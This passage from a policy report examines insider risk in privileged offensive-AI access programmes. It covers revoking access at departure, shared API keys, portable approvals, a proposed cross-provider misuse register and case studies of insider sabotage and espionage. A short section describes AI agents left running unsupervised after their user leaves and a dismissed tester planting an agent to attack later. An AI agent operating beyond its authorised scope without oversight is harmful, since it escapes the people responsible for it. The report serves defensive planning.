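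Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. It told CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background checks, which did not reach back to the twins' 2015 convictions (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). An online search for either name would have turned up the convictions. A seven-year check of Muneeb's employment should also have covered part of the time when he was probably in prison, so asking where he had worked in 2017 might have been enough.

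FEDagent's *Contractor’s Background Checks Under Scrutiny after Massive Breach*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the inspector general's office at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation offered Sohaib a job and looked into his past. Officials there then warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were an insider threat. If that is right, Opexus knew it was dismissing two people with hacking convictions and still missed one of their accounts.

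Opexus has since lengthened its standard background check to ten years. That would have caught both brothers when it hired them, but if the ten years run from the conviction, it would have missed them by the second half of 2025. The company admitted that it had handled the dismissals badly, and it retrained its personnel staff.

If Opexus had closed both accounts at 4:50 p.m. on 18 February, Muneeb could not have used his to delete the databases. But on 1 February, while the brothers still worked there, Sohaib had looked up the password of a person who had complained to the EEOC and given it to Muneeb. Someone then used it to get into the complainant's email. Closing the accounts promptly could not have prevented this, but a better check before hiring could have prevented both the email intrusion and the deletion.

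Removing people's access when they leave is a more dependable safeguard than background checks, because the employer doesn't have to predict who will turn against it. A background check can find only people with a record, and most people who sabotage an employer may not have one.

### What CERT found about people who leave

CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001. Its *Insider Threat Study* with the US Secret Service (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002. Former employees or contractors carried out 59% of the attacks. Employers had fired 48% of these former workers and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned. Only 30% of all the saboteurs had been arrested before.

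Removing a person's own account was often not enough. In 26% of the cases, the attacker got in after leaving because the employer had not disabled their access. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it but the attacker found another way in. Across the whole sample, a third of the attackers used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorised account they had created. One dismissed administrator put his former employer's system out of action for three days. The company had closed his account immediately but had forgotten his remote access and had not changed the system's main password.

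The study looked only at attackers, so its figures don't show whether removing access fails more often than it works. If an employer closes an account and the former employee gives up, no attack takes place and the case never enters the sample. The figures also don't show that a quarter of all people who leave keep their access. To measure that share, an auditor would have to compare lists of people who have left with lists of open accounts.

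The sample is good evidence of how former employees attack, but other limits make it poor evidence of how often they do. The researchers found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and many employers never report an attack. The cases are also more than 20 years old, and 63% come from information and telecommunications companies.

Insiders who steal intellectual property tend to act at a different time from saboteurs. Most steal it within 30 days of leaving, according to *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), which repeats a finding from CERT's earlier models. One of those models, described in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues), is based on only 35 cases.

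Hanley and colleagues analysed 50 thefts, chosen from 64 in CERT's database because they were likely to have left technical traces. Choosing cases this way probably overstates how much of this theft a company could detect by monitoring. Publicity also affects which cases CERT hears about. In a survey the researchers cite, organisations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. In 14 of the 50 thefts, the thief used remote access, often just before resigning or soon after accepting a job with a competitor.

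If the 30-day finding holds for users of offensive AI, removing access on the last day will often be too late. A tester who has accepted another job could spend the notice period collecting exploits and reports on unfixed flaws. When someone resigns, the employer could end their access early if they have no testing left to do, and otherwise review their recent use. Removing everyone's access at resignation would interrupt many people who still have work to finish, and most people who resign are honest.

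That review should start on the day of the resignation. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, so if a tester misuses the model on the day they resign and leaves a month later, Anthropic may delete its copy of the data at about the time they leave. The employer should make sure it has its own records before then.

### When the former employee is innocent

A former employee's account is a risk while it stays active, even if its owner never uses it again. In February 2024, the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA described a break-in at a state government organisation in *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*. CISA concluded that an unidentified attacker had used a former employee's administrator account, which the organisation had not disabled promptly after the person left. The attacker had probably found the password in data leaked elsewhere.

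The attacker also got into a second administrator's account. Both accounts required only a password. The organisation learned of the break-in only when documents about its users and computers appeared on a site that trades in stolen data. Investigators found no sign that the attacker had reached the cloud systems where the organisation kept its sensitive data.

This was one incident, but CISA says that attackers commonly use former employees' accounts. These accounts are useful to attackers because their owners no longer sign in and so will not notice unusual activity. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak holders would make this kind of takeover much harder, but they would not stop a former employee who still has the key.

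### Deadlines for removing access

Three sets of US or industry rules give employers very different amounts of time:

| Rule | Time allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 201, the standard for US federal identity cards | 18 hours to cancel the card's electronic credentials, if the agency can't collect the card | When someone notifies the card's issuer |
| CIP-004, a security standard for North American electricity grids | 24 hours to remove remote access and unescorted physical access | When the employer takes the action that ends the job |
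| PCI DSS, the payment-card standard | None: the company must remove access immediately | When the job ends |

When a deadline starts can matter more than how many hours it allows. Suppose an employee leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the personnel department notifies everyone else at 9 a.m. on Monday. Under the grid rule, the employer must remove the access by 5 p.m. on Saturday, 24 hours after the person left. Under the identity-card rule, the 18 hours start with Monday's notice and end at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, 82 hours after the person left.

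None of these rules was written for offensive AI, and a limit of 18 or 24 hours would be too long for a hostile dismissal. Opexus could have met either limit and still lost all 96 databases, since Muneeb needed less than an hour. "Immediately" is the right standard, but it is hard to audit without a more precise definition. An auditor could check, for example, whether the company had removed every form of access before it told the person they were dismissed.

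Removing access before telling an employee they are being let go takes preparation. The personnel department has to warn whoever controls the accounts in advance, and that person needs a complete list of what to close. If two people are leaving, someone should confirm that both have lost access before the meeting starts. An employee who suddenly can't sign in may guess what is coming, but an awkward half-hour is acceptable when that person can use a model to write exploits.

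An ordinary resignation doesn't require the same secrecy. The employer can set access to end at the close of the last working day, or earlier if the person has finished testing. Grid operators have up to 30 days to change shared passwords that a former employee knows, which would be much too long for a shared key to a restricted AI model.

### Access through the employer's login

An employer can remove privileged AI access quickly if staff reach it through the company's own login, as they must in Daybreak Red. Once the company closes that login, the former employee can no longer sign in to the model, and the provider doesn't need to know that they have left. (Sessions that are already open may last a little longer.)

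If access isn't removed automatically when an employee leaves, an administrator has to remember to remove it. OpenAI's contract terms limit access to the company's own personnel, which rules out former employees, but they don't specify how many hours the company has to remove them.

Suppose a company has 75 users and 15% of them, about 11 people, leave each year. If it removes their access only at six-monthly reviews, each keeps access for an average of three months after leaving. On average, almost three former employees would then have access at any time (11 departures a year × 0.25 years). If the company instead removes each person's access within a day, former employees would have access on no more than about 11 days a year.

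| How the person has access | What ends it when they leave | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Company login | The employer closes the login | Open sessions, for a short time |
| Separate account in the company's workspace | An administrator removes the user | Full access until someone remembers |
| Shared API key | The company replaces the key | Access for anyone who copied the old key |
| AI agent with its own credentials | The company stops the agent | Work that nobody is supervising |
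| Approval on a personal account | Nothing automatic | The whole approval |

### Individual approvals that outlast a job

An individual approval for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access belongs to the person, not their employer. If someone approved for Blue resigns or loses their job, their passport, security key and subscription stay the same, and nothing in the account prompts a new check.

The employer is unlikely to report the departure, because it may not know that the approval exists. OpenAI's terms for companies do not mention approvals that employees hold personally, so the company's duty to report changes and its responsibility for its own credentials do not cover them. A company could dismiss a tester for misusing a model and immediately remove them from its workspace, and the tester would still have their personal access.

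A person's approval should often continue after they leave an employer. Independent researchers find many important flaws, and a tester between jobs may look for bugs in open-source software. Losing a job doesn't make someone less skilled or less honest. Removing approval automatically would also punish people for being laid off and give employers power over an approval they did not grant.

The case is different if the holder's reason for access was their job. Someone who told OpenAI that they needed Blue to protect a hospital's network no longer has that reason after leaving the hospital. They may have another, but OpenAI has not considered it. When someone applies, the provider could ask whether the intended use depends on a particular employer. If it does, the provider should record the employer and check from time to time that the person still works there.

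One easy way to check that a holder still works for the same employer is to send a confirmation link to their work email address each month. Someone who has left should no longer be able to open it. If the holder doesn't respond, the provider can send a reminder and then ask what they now use the model for, without assuming that they have done anything wrong. This check would fail if the employer left the mailbox open. Holders who don't want their employer to see the messages could provide other evidence instead.

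Suppose 2,000 people hold approvals that depend on their jobs, and 15% of them leave those jobs each year. With a yearly check, a departure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so at any time about 150 people hold an approval based on a job they no longer have. With a monthly check, the number falls to about 12 or 13. Most of them would be harmless in either case, but monthly checks would let the provider ask each one about their new circumstances while the answer was still easy to verify.

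Employers have a separate problem if staff use personal approvals for company work. A tester whose company is slow to arrange access might use a personal Blue account to examine the company's software. When the tester leaves, the conversation history stays in an account that the company can't search or close, and it may describe flaws that the company hasn't fixed. A company should prohibit this or provide its own access quickly enough that staff don't need personal accounts. Asking about personal accounts at an exit interview is worthwhile, but by then the employer has to rely on the person's honesty.

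### Contractors

A contractor can stop working for a client without leaving their own employer. The client's personnel system may have no record of them, in which case its administrators get no notice to remove the contractor's access. In one case Hanley and colleagues studied, a company did not end two software developers' remote access after their contracts finished. The developers believed they owned the programs they had written and used the access to download the code.

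The simplest remedy is to set a contractor's access, on the day the work begins, to expire when the contract does. If the client extends the contract, a manager can extend the access. If an administrator forgets, the contractor's work is interrupted, but the access does not stay open. When access comes from the testing firm's own approval, the client has no account to close, so it must withdraw its permission to test, and the firm must make sure its staff stop.

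Some contractors work for several clients at once. When one contract ends, they should lose access to that client's workspace but keep access to their other clients' workspaces.

### Shared keys

Closing a former employee's login doesn't disable an API key they copied. The company has to replace the key, and a large company may have to update many programs that depend on it, which gives administrators a reason to delay. In the sabotage cases, Keeney and colleagues found that 15% of the attackers used shared group accounts, such as those for system administrators, and 13% used company accounts.

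Anthropic limits keys in Defense Access to seven days, so a tester who copies a key on their last day can use it for at most a week. That is still long enough to do serious damage, so the employer should replace the key on the day the tester leaves. The problem should mostly disappear from Defense Access on 15 December, when Anthropic stops accepting API keys there.

It is safer to give each program its own credential and keep staff from seeing it. Then the company doesn't have to replace those credentials when someone leaves, unless that person administered the system that issues them.

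### Agents that keep running

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A tester might start an agent on Friday afternoon to look for flaws in hundreds of programs, and leave the company that evening. Whether the agent keeps running depends on whose credentials it uses. If it runs under the tester's login, it may stop partway through when the company closes the account, but if it uses a project key or its own identity, it will carry on.

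An agent that stops suddenly when its user leaves may leave a test system half-changed or never report a serious flaw it has found. If the agent keeps running, nobody is watching it, and its reports may go to a closed mailbox. If it goes beyond the systems it is allowed to test, the company may struggle to find out who was responsible.

A dismissed tester could also set up an agent to attack later. Insiders did this with simpler software before AI agents existed. In one of CERT's cases, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer planted a logic bomb, a hidden program that does damage when certain conditions are met. After the company dismissed him, the bomb went off and deleted the only remaining copy of the software that ran its manufacturing. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

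Companies should keep a list of agents and scheduled tasks, with a named owner for each. When someone resigns, their manager can transfer each agent to a colleague or shut it down in an orderly way before the last day. After a hostile dismissal, the company should pause all of the person's agents immediately, even if this interrupts a test, because a half-finished test is usually easier to repair than an attack. Someone else should then inspect the agents before restarting any of them.

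## Taking approval to a new employer

When a tester changes employers, the new employer has to decide how much of the old approval to accept. Accepting all of it lets the person start work quickly but carries over any mistake in the earlier vetting. Vetting the person again takes longer, and the new employer may never learn why they left the last job.

### Transfer, upgrade and re-establishment

*Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (ODNI and OPM, 2024) defines three situations in US government vetting. ODNI oversees security clearances, and OPM oversees checks on federal employees. In a transfer of trust, someone the government has already vetted moves to a new agency or contractor, even if the old and new contractors work for the same agency. In an upgrade, a person takes on duties that require a deeper investigation. Re-establishment of trust applies to people who return after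 a break from government work.

In March, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026) told agencies to accept existing favourable decisions when people transfer and to try to complete qualifying cases in three days. The new agency must still look up the person's record. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026), which covers fitness for government work rather than clearances, requires the agency to accept the earlier investigation if it was deep enough and the person is still in continuous vetting.

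The agency can reconsider the earlier decision if the record shows conduct that conflicts with the new duties, such as driving offences for a driving job. If OPM has a case open against the person, the agency must wait for the outcome before appointing them, although an open case is not a finding against them.

Someone moving from a low-risk job to a high-risk one needs a new investigation at the higher level, but someone moving the other way does not.

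For people returning after a gap, the checks depend on how long they were away. *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, says a gap of more than 24 months used to require a full new investigation. Under the new rules, someone away for less than 36 months fills in a new questionnaire and gives fingerprints. For an absence of 36 months to five years, investigators also run selected checks. ClearanceJobs expected the supporting computer systems to be ready by fiscal year 2027.

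The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reinstatement of access authorization* is stricter. It allows the commission to reinstate one of its own clearances only within 24 months, and only if the person has stayed with the same employer throughout.

People can also leave a job while a question about them is still open. ODNI and OPM tell agencies to stop investigating someone who no longer works for the government, unless another rule lets them continue. That saves money, but a resignation could leave an allegation unresolved. For serious misconduct in a federal job, OPM can still finish the case and ban the person from federal employment, even if they resign or transfer. An AI provider should likewise finish a misuse review after the tester has left, because the former employer has little reason to.

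### Shared records at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants often need the same specialists for short periods, so their rules have to deal with people who keep arriving and leaving. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas, and anyone who could affect its safety or security through a computer, including remotely. A plant may rely on information that other plants have gathered about the person. What it must check again depends on how long the person has been away:

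| Time away, after leaving on good terms | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, take an updated personal history and verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Carry out a background investigation, but it may restore access up to five business days before finishing the employment check |
| More than 365 days but less than 3 years | Investigate the time since the person last had access, and arrange a psychological assessment |
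| 3 years or more | Repeat the full initial process |

These periods apply only to people who left on good terms. If another plant has denied someone access or ended it unfavourably, the new plant must not let them in, even under escort, until it has completed the full initial process, including a thorough new investigation. It may then grant them access.

Applicants must disclose earlier denials, and hiding one is enough reason to refuse them. They must also agree to let plants share information about them, so the system doesn't rely on their being honest. With that consent, a plant that has denied someone access must provide the information when another plant asks. If a plant discovers something seriously adverse about a person who has access elsewhere, it must tell the other plants the same day.

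The rules also prevent an administrative delay from looking like misconduct. If a plant withdraws access because a check is late through no fault of the worker, it must tell other plants but may not record the withdrawal as a denial. Once the worker passes the check, the plant must remove anything linking them to the withdrawal.

Even these rules use inconsistent terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization reinstatement* (2013), part of a separate set of rules on drug and alcohol testing, uses "reinstatement" for an absence of 31 to 365 days. The access rules call that an "update" and use "reinstatement" for the next, longer period. Organisations that share records need to agree on what each label means, or one may misread another's decision.

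### Departure notices in the securities industry

When a registered employee leaves a US securities firm, the firm has 30 days to file a notice called Form U5 with FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, and must give the employee a copy. The firm must state whether the person left voluntarily and, if it dismissed them or permitted them to resign, explain why. It must also answer questions about internal reviews, criminal charges and customer complaints. A firm that wants to hire the person must read the latest Form U5.

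A firm that wants to get rid of someone quietly can write "violation of company policy" or "loss of confidence", which could mean anything from a late expense claim to fraud. A vague entry avoids an argument with the former employee, but any harm falls on the next firm. In 2010, FINRA reminded firms to give enough detail for a reasonable reader to understand what had happened.

Firms can also make an entry too harsh. Departing brokers often try to take clients with them, so the old firm may gain from a damaging explanation. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court ruled that an employer's statements on the form cannot be the basis of a defamation claim, even if they are malicious. Courts in some other states give employers less protection. Strong protection reduces the legal risk of reporting real misconduct, but also of lying about a former broker who is now a rival.

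A record of misconduct doesn't always keep someone out of an industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about half of US financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and that 44% of those had another job in the industry within a year. Some of them may have deserved a second chance, but the paper also found that advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more, and that the firms hiring them tended to have worse records.

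### Harold Martin

Shared records help only if someone has noticed a problem and written it down. Harold Martin worked for at least seven companies as a contractor at US government agencies between 1993 and 2016, with clearances up to Top Secret, according to the Justice Department's account of his guilty plea. Starting in the late 1990s, he took classified material home. In August 2016, the FBI found large quantities of paper and digital files in his house and car. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to illegally keeping national defence information and received a nine-year sentence. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the material to anyone.

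Martin came to his last employer with a valid clearance and two decades of sensitive work for a series of companies. His record looked excellent, but it showed only that nobody had caught him. When each employer relies on the same clearance, being hired by seven of them does not mean that each has independently judged someone trustworthy.

Fresh vetting at each move might have helped. If each new employer had independently had a 20% chance of discovering the theft, the chance of catching him over six moves would have been about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). The real chance would probably have been lower, because files hidden at home don't appear in credit reports or criminal records, so every employer could have run the same checks and missed them. A register of removals would not have helped, because it would have contained nothing about him. The government had a better chance of catching him through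 controls on what he copied and carried out of the building.

For AI access too, an earlier approval is weak evidence that someone used the access properly. A new employer learns more by asking the previous employer whether anyone reviewed the person's use of the model and, if so, what the reviewer found.

### How access moves between AI customers

Anthropic says an approval does not carry over to an applicant's other organisations. An "organisation" here is an account with Anthropic, not an employer. Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organisations, so a company that wants privileged access through both must apply twice.

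A tester who loses access can still regain it quickly by joining another approved company. Suppose Priya works at a testing firm with Red Team Access, and the firm dismisses her for using the model against a system she had no permission to test. Another approved firm then hires her into its named testing team. Its administrator can add her on her first day without a new application to Anthropic. The second firm has attested that it runs background checks, but a criminal records check would not reveal her dismissal if the matter was never reported to the police.

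Anthropic's rules on upgrades are more like the government's. Customers with a Console or Enterprise account can apply for a higher tier and keep Defense Access while Anthropic reviews the application. Applicants it refuses can reapply after seven days. That wait is sensible for someone who sent the wrong document, but the programme guide doesn't set a longer one for someone Anthropic has removed for misuse.

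OpenAI and Anthropic vet people separately and can reach different decisions about the same person. A security researcher described one such case in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic approved the researcher instantly, but the researcher repeatedly failed OpenAI's process despite passing its identity check. A colleague on the same team passed OpenAI's process after a few attempts. The researcher blamed a software fault, while OpenAI's support staff said they could not explain individual results.

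Two AI providers can reach different decisions about the same person without either being wrong, because they offer different models and safeguards. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that government agencies can also reach different decisions about people with similar backgrounds because their missions and risks differ. The forum thread shows why a provider should not treat a rival's refusal as evidence of bad character when nobody can say what caused it.

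### The case for a shared register

A shared register would let a provider find out whether another provider had removed an applicant for misuse. Without one, a person who has lost access has a good chance of regaining it elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI removes a tester for a deliberate attack, and two other providers, unaware of this, each have an 80% chance of approving the tester. If their decisions are independent, the tester has a 96% chance of getting into at least one programme (1 − 0.2²).

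Better vetting by each provider would still miss some past misuse. The best evidence is often the first provider's record of what the person asked its model to do, which no court or credit agency holds. If the first provider never contacts the police, the next provider has no public record to find.

As a simpler first step, providers could ask applicants whether another provider has ever removed them, and treat a false answer as grounds for removal. Honest applicants would explain what happened, and lying would carry some risk. But a provider has no reliable way to discover a lie. Nuclear plants can ask the same question more effectively because they can check the answer against one another's records.

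### Objections to a register

The most serious objection to automatically applying one provider's removals at the others is that one company's mistake could shut someone out of the whole industry. Suppose three providers each remove 1% of their innocent approved users every year. If their errors are independent, an innocent person who uses all three has a one-in-a-million chance of losing access to all of them in the same year. If each removal applied at all three, the chance would rise to about 3%, roughly 30,000 times higher.

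Removals would be a poor basis for a register because many have nothing to do with misuse, such as those that followed OpenAI's verification fault or a cancelled subscription. Unconfirmed alerts would be even worse, since most flagged holders are probably innocent.

Privacy law limits what providers could share. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and especially restricts private companies' records of criminal offences. A register entry saying that someone attempted an illegal intrusion could fall under those restrictions even if the person was never charged. Applicants' consent may not provide a legal basis, because it may not count as freely given if refusing means losing the tools they need for work.

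A false entry could also be defamatory. A provider would be safer recording a specific, provable fact, such as "tested a system after its owner withdrew permission", than calling someone malicious. But fear of being sued could lead providers to use the vague wording found on Form U5, which would make the register less useful and still damage the person's reputation.

Competition law raises a different problem. AI providers are rivals, and an agreement among rivals not to serve someone can be an illegal boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the exchange broke antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer without giving him notice or a reason. AI providers would be in a stronger position if they shared facts but each made its own decision. They would need particular care when the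 person worked for a competitor, since some AI companies also sell security products.

### A narrow register

These objections rule out a general blacklist, but a much narrower register could avoid most of the harm. It would list only people whom a provider had removed for deliberate misuse, after a human reviewer had examined the evidence and the accused had been able to respond. As at nuclear plants, an entry would lead to a full review by the next provider, which could still grant access. Lapsed settings, failed identity checks and open investigations would not be recorded.

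Only providers should be able to add entries. An employer might accuse a tester out of spite or to keep them from joining a competitor, but a provider can at least check the accusation against its own usage records. The provider would have to keep that evidence past its usual deletion date. Nuclear plants keep records of access denials for at least five years. Entries should also have an end date, because a mistake someone made at 22 becomes weaker evidence about them over time.

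AI companies could adapt an existing channel to share decisions about individuals. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Sharing technical warnings is easier than sharing names, because a warning about an attack method can be useful without identifying anyone. The members would need new rules, and probably legal advice in each country, before sharing names this way.

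Even a well-run register would miss Priya. Her employer dismissed her, but no provider would have removed her unless the firm reported the misuse or the provider found it independently. A provider could close that gap by requiring approved firms to report confirmed misuse and asking them to name each person they add. It could then recognise Priya when the second firm added her, and review her case before her access began.

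## Changes in a person's life and loyalties

Even a well-run register would list only people who had been caught. A tester with a clean record, a real job and a real need for the model can still start to misuse it. Whether providers should put more effort into entry checks or later ones depends partly on whether such people decide to misuse the model before they apply for access or after they have had it for years.

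### Bad intent at the start or later

Much of the evidence comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that keeps a database of Americans who spied. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analyses 150 of them using public sources. Some defected, died or received immunity before they could be convicted.

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. They give no percentage, and it would be hard to establish what someone intended when they took a job decades ago, but other findings support their conclusion. The spies who did the most harm were generally older people who had held positions of trust for some years, and twice as many spies volunteered as were recruited. The researchers therefore wanted the government to spend more on re-evaluating people who already had clearances.

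One exception was James Clark, who had been spying for ten years when he applied for a contractor's clearance in 1986. He lied about his long involvement in radical and communist groups and received a Secret clearance, which the Army reaffirmed in 1992. At least six people in the sample gained or kept a clearance while they were spying, including James Hall, an Army warrant officer who passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle. Repeating an entry check can therefore fail to catch someone who is already spying.

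In the months before they first tried to spy, 27% of the spies had gone through a divorce, a bereavement, a new relationship, a move or a similar change. The true share is probably higher, because press reports often leave out such details. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) extended the analysis to 209 people, including some who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws. A third had trouble with debt, and 21% showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem builds up over months until some event, such as another lawyer's bill in a divorce, makes spying look like the solution.

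These figures can't identify future spies, because they don't show how common the same troubles are among people who never spy. In the 2002 sample, 80% had shown at least one kind of behaviour that counts against a person under the clearance rules. If 40% of other clearance holders have done so, learning that someone has shown such behaviour only doubles the odds that they are a spy, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Herbig and Wiskoff themselves note that most people have ups and downs in any eight-month period. Heuer writes in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a training text for US defence staff, that stable people generally respond to such strains by learning from them, working harder or lowering their expectations.

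The database also contains only spies whom the authorities identified and whose cases became public. Someone who spied carefully, lived modestly and never argued with a manager is less likely to be in it. Spying also differs from misusing an AI model, because a holder who wants to attack a former employer doesn't have to find a buyer, as a spy does. The studies give providers a good reason to keep checking people after approval, but not to treat divorced or indebted holders as suspects.

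### The critical-path model

The psychologist Eric Shaw and his colleague Laura Sellers tried to explain why a few troubled employees harm their organisations when most do not. In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described four kinds of factor that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Predispositions are what the person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
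2. Stressors put pressure on those weaknesses. They include a death in the family, a bad performance review and debt.
3. Concerning behaviours are signs that other people can see, such as security violations, unreported foreign travel or arguments with colleagues.
4. A poor organisational response makes things worse. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person without considering what they might do next.

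Attackers usually make some preparations first, which colleagues may notice. Shaw includes these preparations, called "crime scripts", in a later overview of the model. Very few employees show all four factors. Good management or a change in circumstances can take someone off the path at any point.

The fourth factor is the most useful to employers because they can change their own conduct more easily than an employee's past or marriage. But much of the supporting evidence has no comparison group. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most people get a poor review or a difficult manager at some point, so this figure is less striking than it seems.

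Shaw and Sellers illustrate the model with three people who had already betrayed or attacked their organisations: Benedict Arnold, Chelsea Manning and Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman. They admit that hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were, and that nobody has shown such methods can reliably predict who will do harm.

In a later pilot, the model's developers scored three groups of people. Staff in good standing averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation 27.0 and known offenders 51.7. The model predicts this order, but some of the gap may come from fuller files, because investigators search an offender's past far more thoroughly than an employer searches an ordinary colleague's. A stronger test would score people before anyone knew what they would do, then follow them for years. The developers say such studies are still needed. They also sell training in the method,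 so they have a financial interest in the results.

For now, the model works better as a checklist for a manager who is already worried about someone than as a way to rank a whole workforce. An AI provider knows almost nothing about its customers' staff, so it could not complete the checklist.

### Peter Williams

Peter Williams had excellent credentials for working with offensive tools. According to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025), he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the companies that became Trenchant, the exploit-development arm of the US defence contractor L3Harris, and rose to general manager.

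From about 2022 to 2025, Williams used his access to his company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. The written contracts he signed also promised him regular payments for follow-on support.

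Williams earned about $1.3 million, and his employer lost $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up a house, watches, jewellery and cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing (CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*).

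His identity, account, employer, job and need for access were all genuine, and only his reliability had failed. The published accounts don't explain when or why he decided to steal, but he had worked in intelligence and exploit development for much of the 15 years before the first known theft, so he probably made the decision late in his career. He spent the money on luxury holidays, clothes and property, which suggests greed more than desperation.

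A yearly renewal would have correctly confirmed that he still ran Trenchant and still needed access. As general manager, he might have signed everyone else's renewals. A financial check might have found his cryptocurrency income, but his spending alone would have been ambiguous, since the head of such a company could probably afford an expensive watch.

The company eventually suspected a leak. Williams led the investigation and dismissed a researcher in early 2025 for supposedly leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. The researcher told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat who worked on iPhone software and had no access to the Chrome material. If he was right, Trenchant kept the thief in his job and gave a skilled exploit developer a real grievance.

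The best chance of catching Williams was probably to record who copied exploit components and have someone outside his control read the records. Even then, his copying might not have stood out, because he took eight components in three years, or one every four and a half months, and a general manager has many legitimate reasons to open his company's products.

The same crime would be even harder for an AI provider to detect. Suppose someone in Williams's position used a restricted model to develop an exploit for a popular phone. If his company does this work every day, the request would look normal and fall within the terms of the company's approval. The crime would begin when he copied the finished exploit and sold it, and the provider could not see him do that. Only the employer could detect it, by controlling where exploits are stored and who can take them out.

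Uren expects governments to respond by encouraging stricter personnel security. But Williams might well have passed a stricter background check, so the case better supports tighter control over copying. It also shows why the decision to renew access for a company's most senior holder should be made by someone who doesn't report to that person. Nobody with access to leaked material should lead the investigation into the leak. A small testing firm may have nobody independent enough, so the provider could require it to name an outside director or auditor.

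### The incident responders who joined the attackers

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which helps companies respond to attacks, and Kevin Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. With Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint employee, they used ransomware called BlackCat to attack US organisations between April and November 2023. One victim paid about $1.2 million, and the three men split their share, according to the Justice Department.

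Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and Martino in April 2026, the Justice Department reported. Goldberg and Martin were each sentenced to four years. Martino was sentenced to 70 months, according to *Insider Aided Ransomware Gang*. Prosecutors said he had also betrayed DigitalMint's clients by revealing their negotiating positions to the BlackCat gang. Five of those clients paid a total of $75.25 million, including $25.66 million from one financial services firm (American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*).

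DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, but the Justice Department does not say whether he had already agreed to take part. If he had, he was one of the rare people who arrive with bad intent, and a favourable reference from Martino would have been worthless. Each man was also the colleague best placed to report the other.

Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are meant for people in these jobs. An employer could spot some misuse by comparing the systems its staff examine with its list of clients, since a responder has no legitimate reason to be on the network of a company that hasn't hired the firm. But this works only if the responder uses the employer's account, and a careful criminal would use another one.

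Martino needed no technical tools to betray his clients, because he only had to pass on what they had told him. Neither an AI provider nor a system for detecting hacking would have caught this. His employer could have compared negotiators' results to see whether one person's clients paid close to their maximum unusually often. That pattern could also arise by chance or because one negotiator handled harder cases, so it would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

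### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins responsible. He was a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980.

Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, but no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. Any lessons from the case therefore depend on the FBI being right about him.

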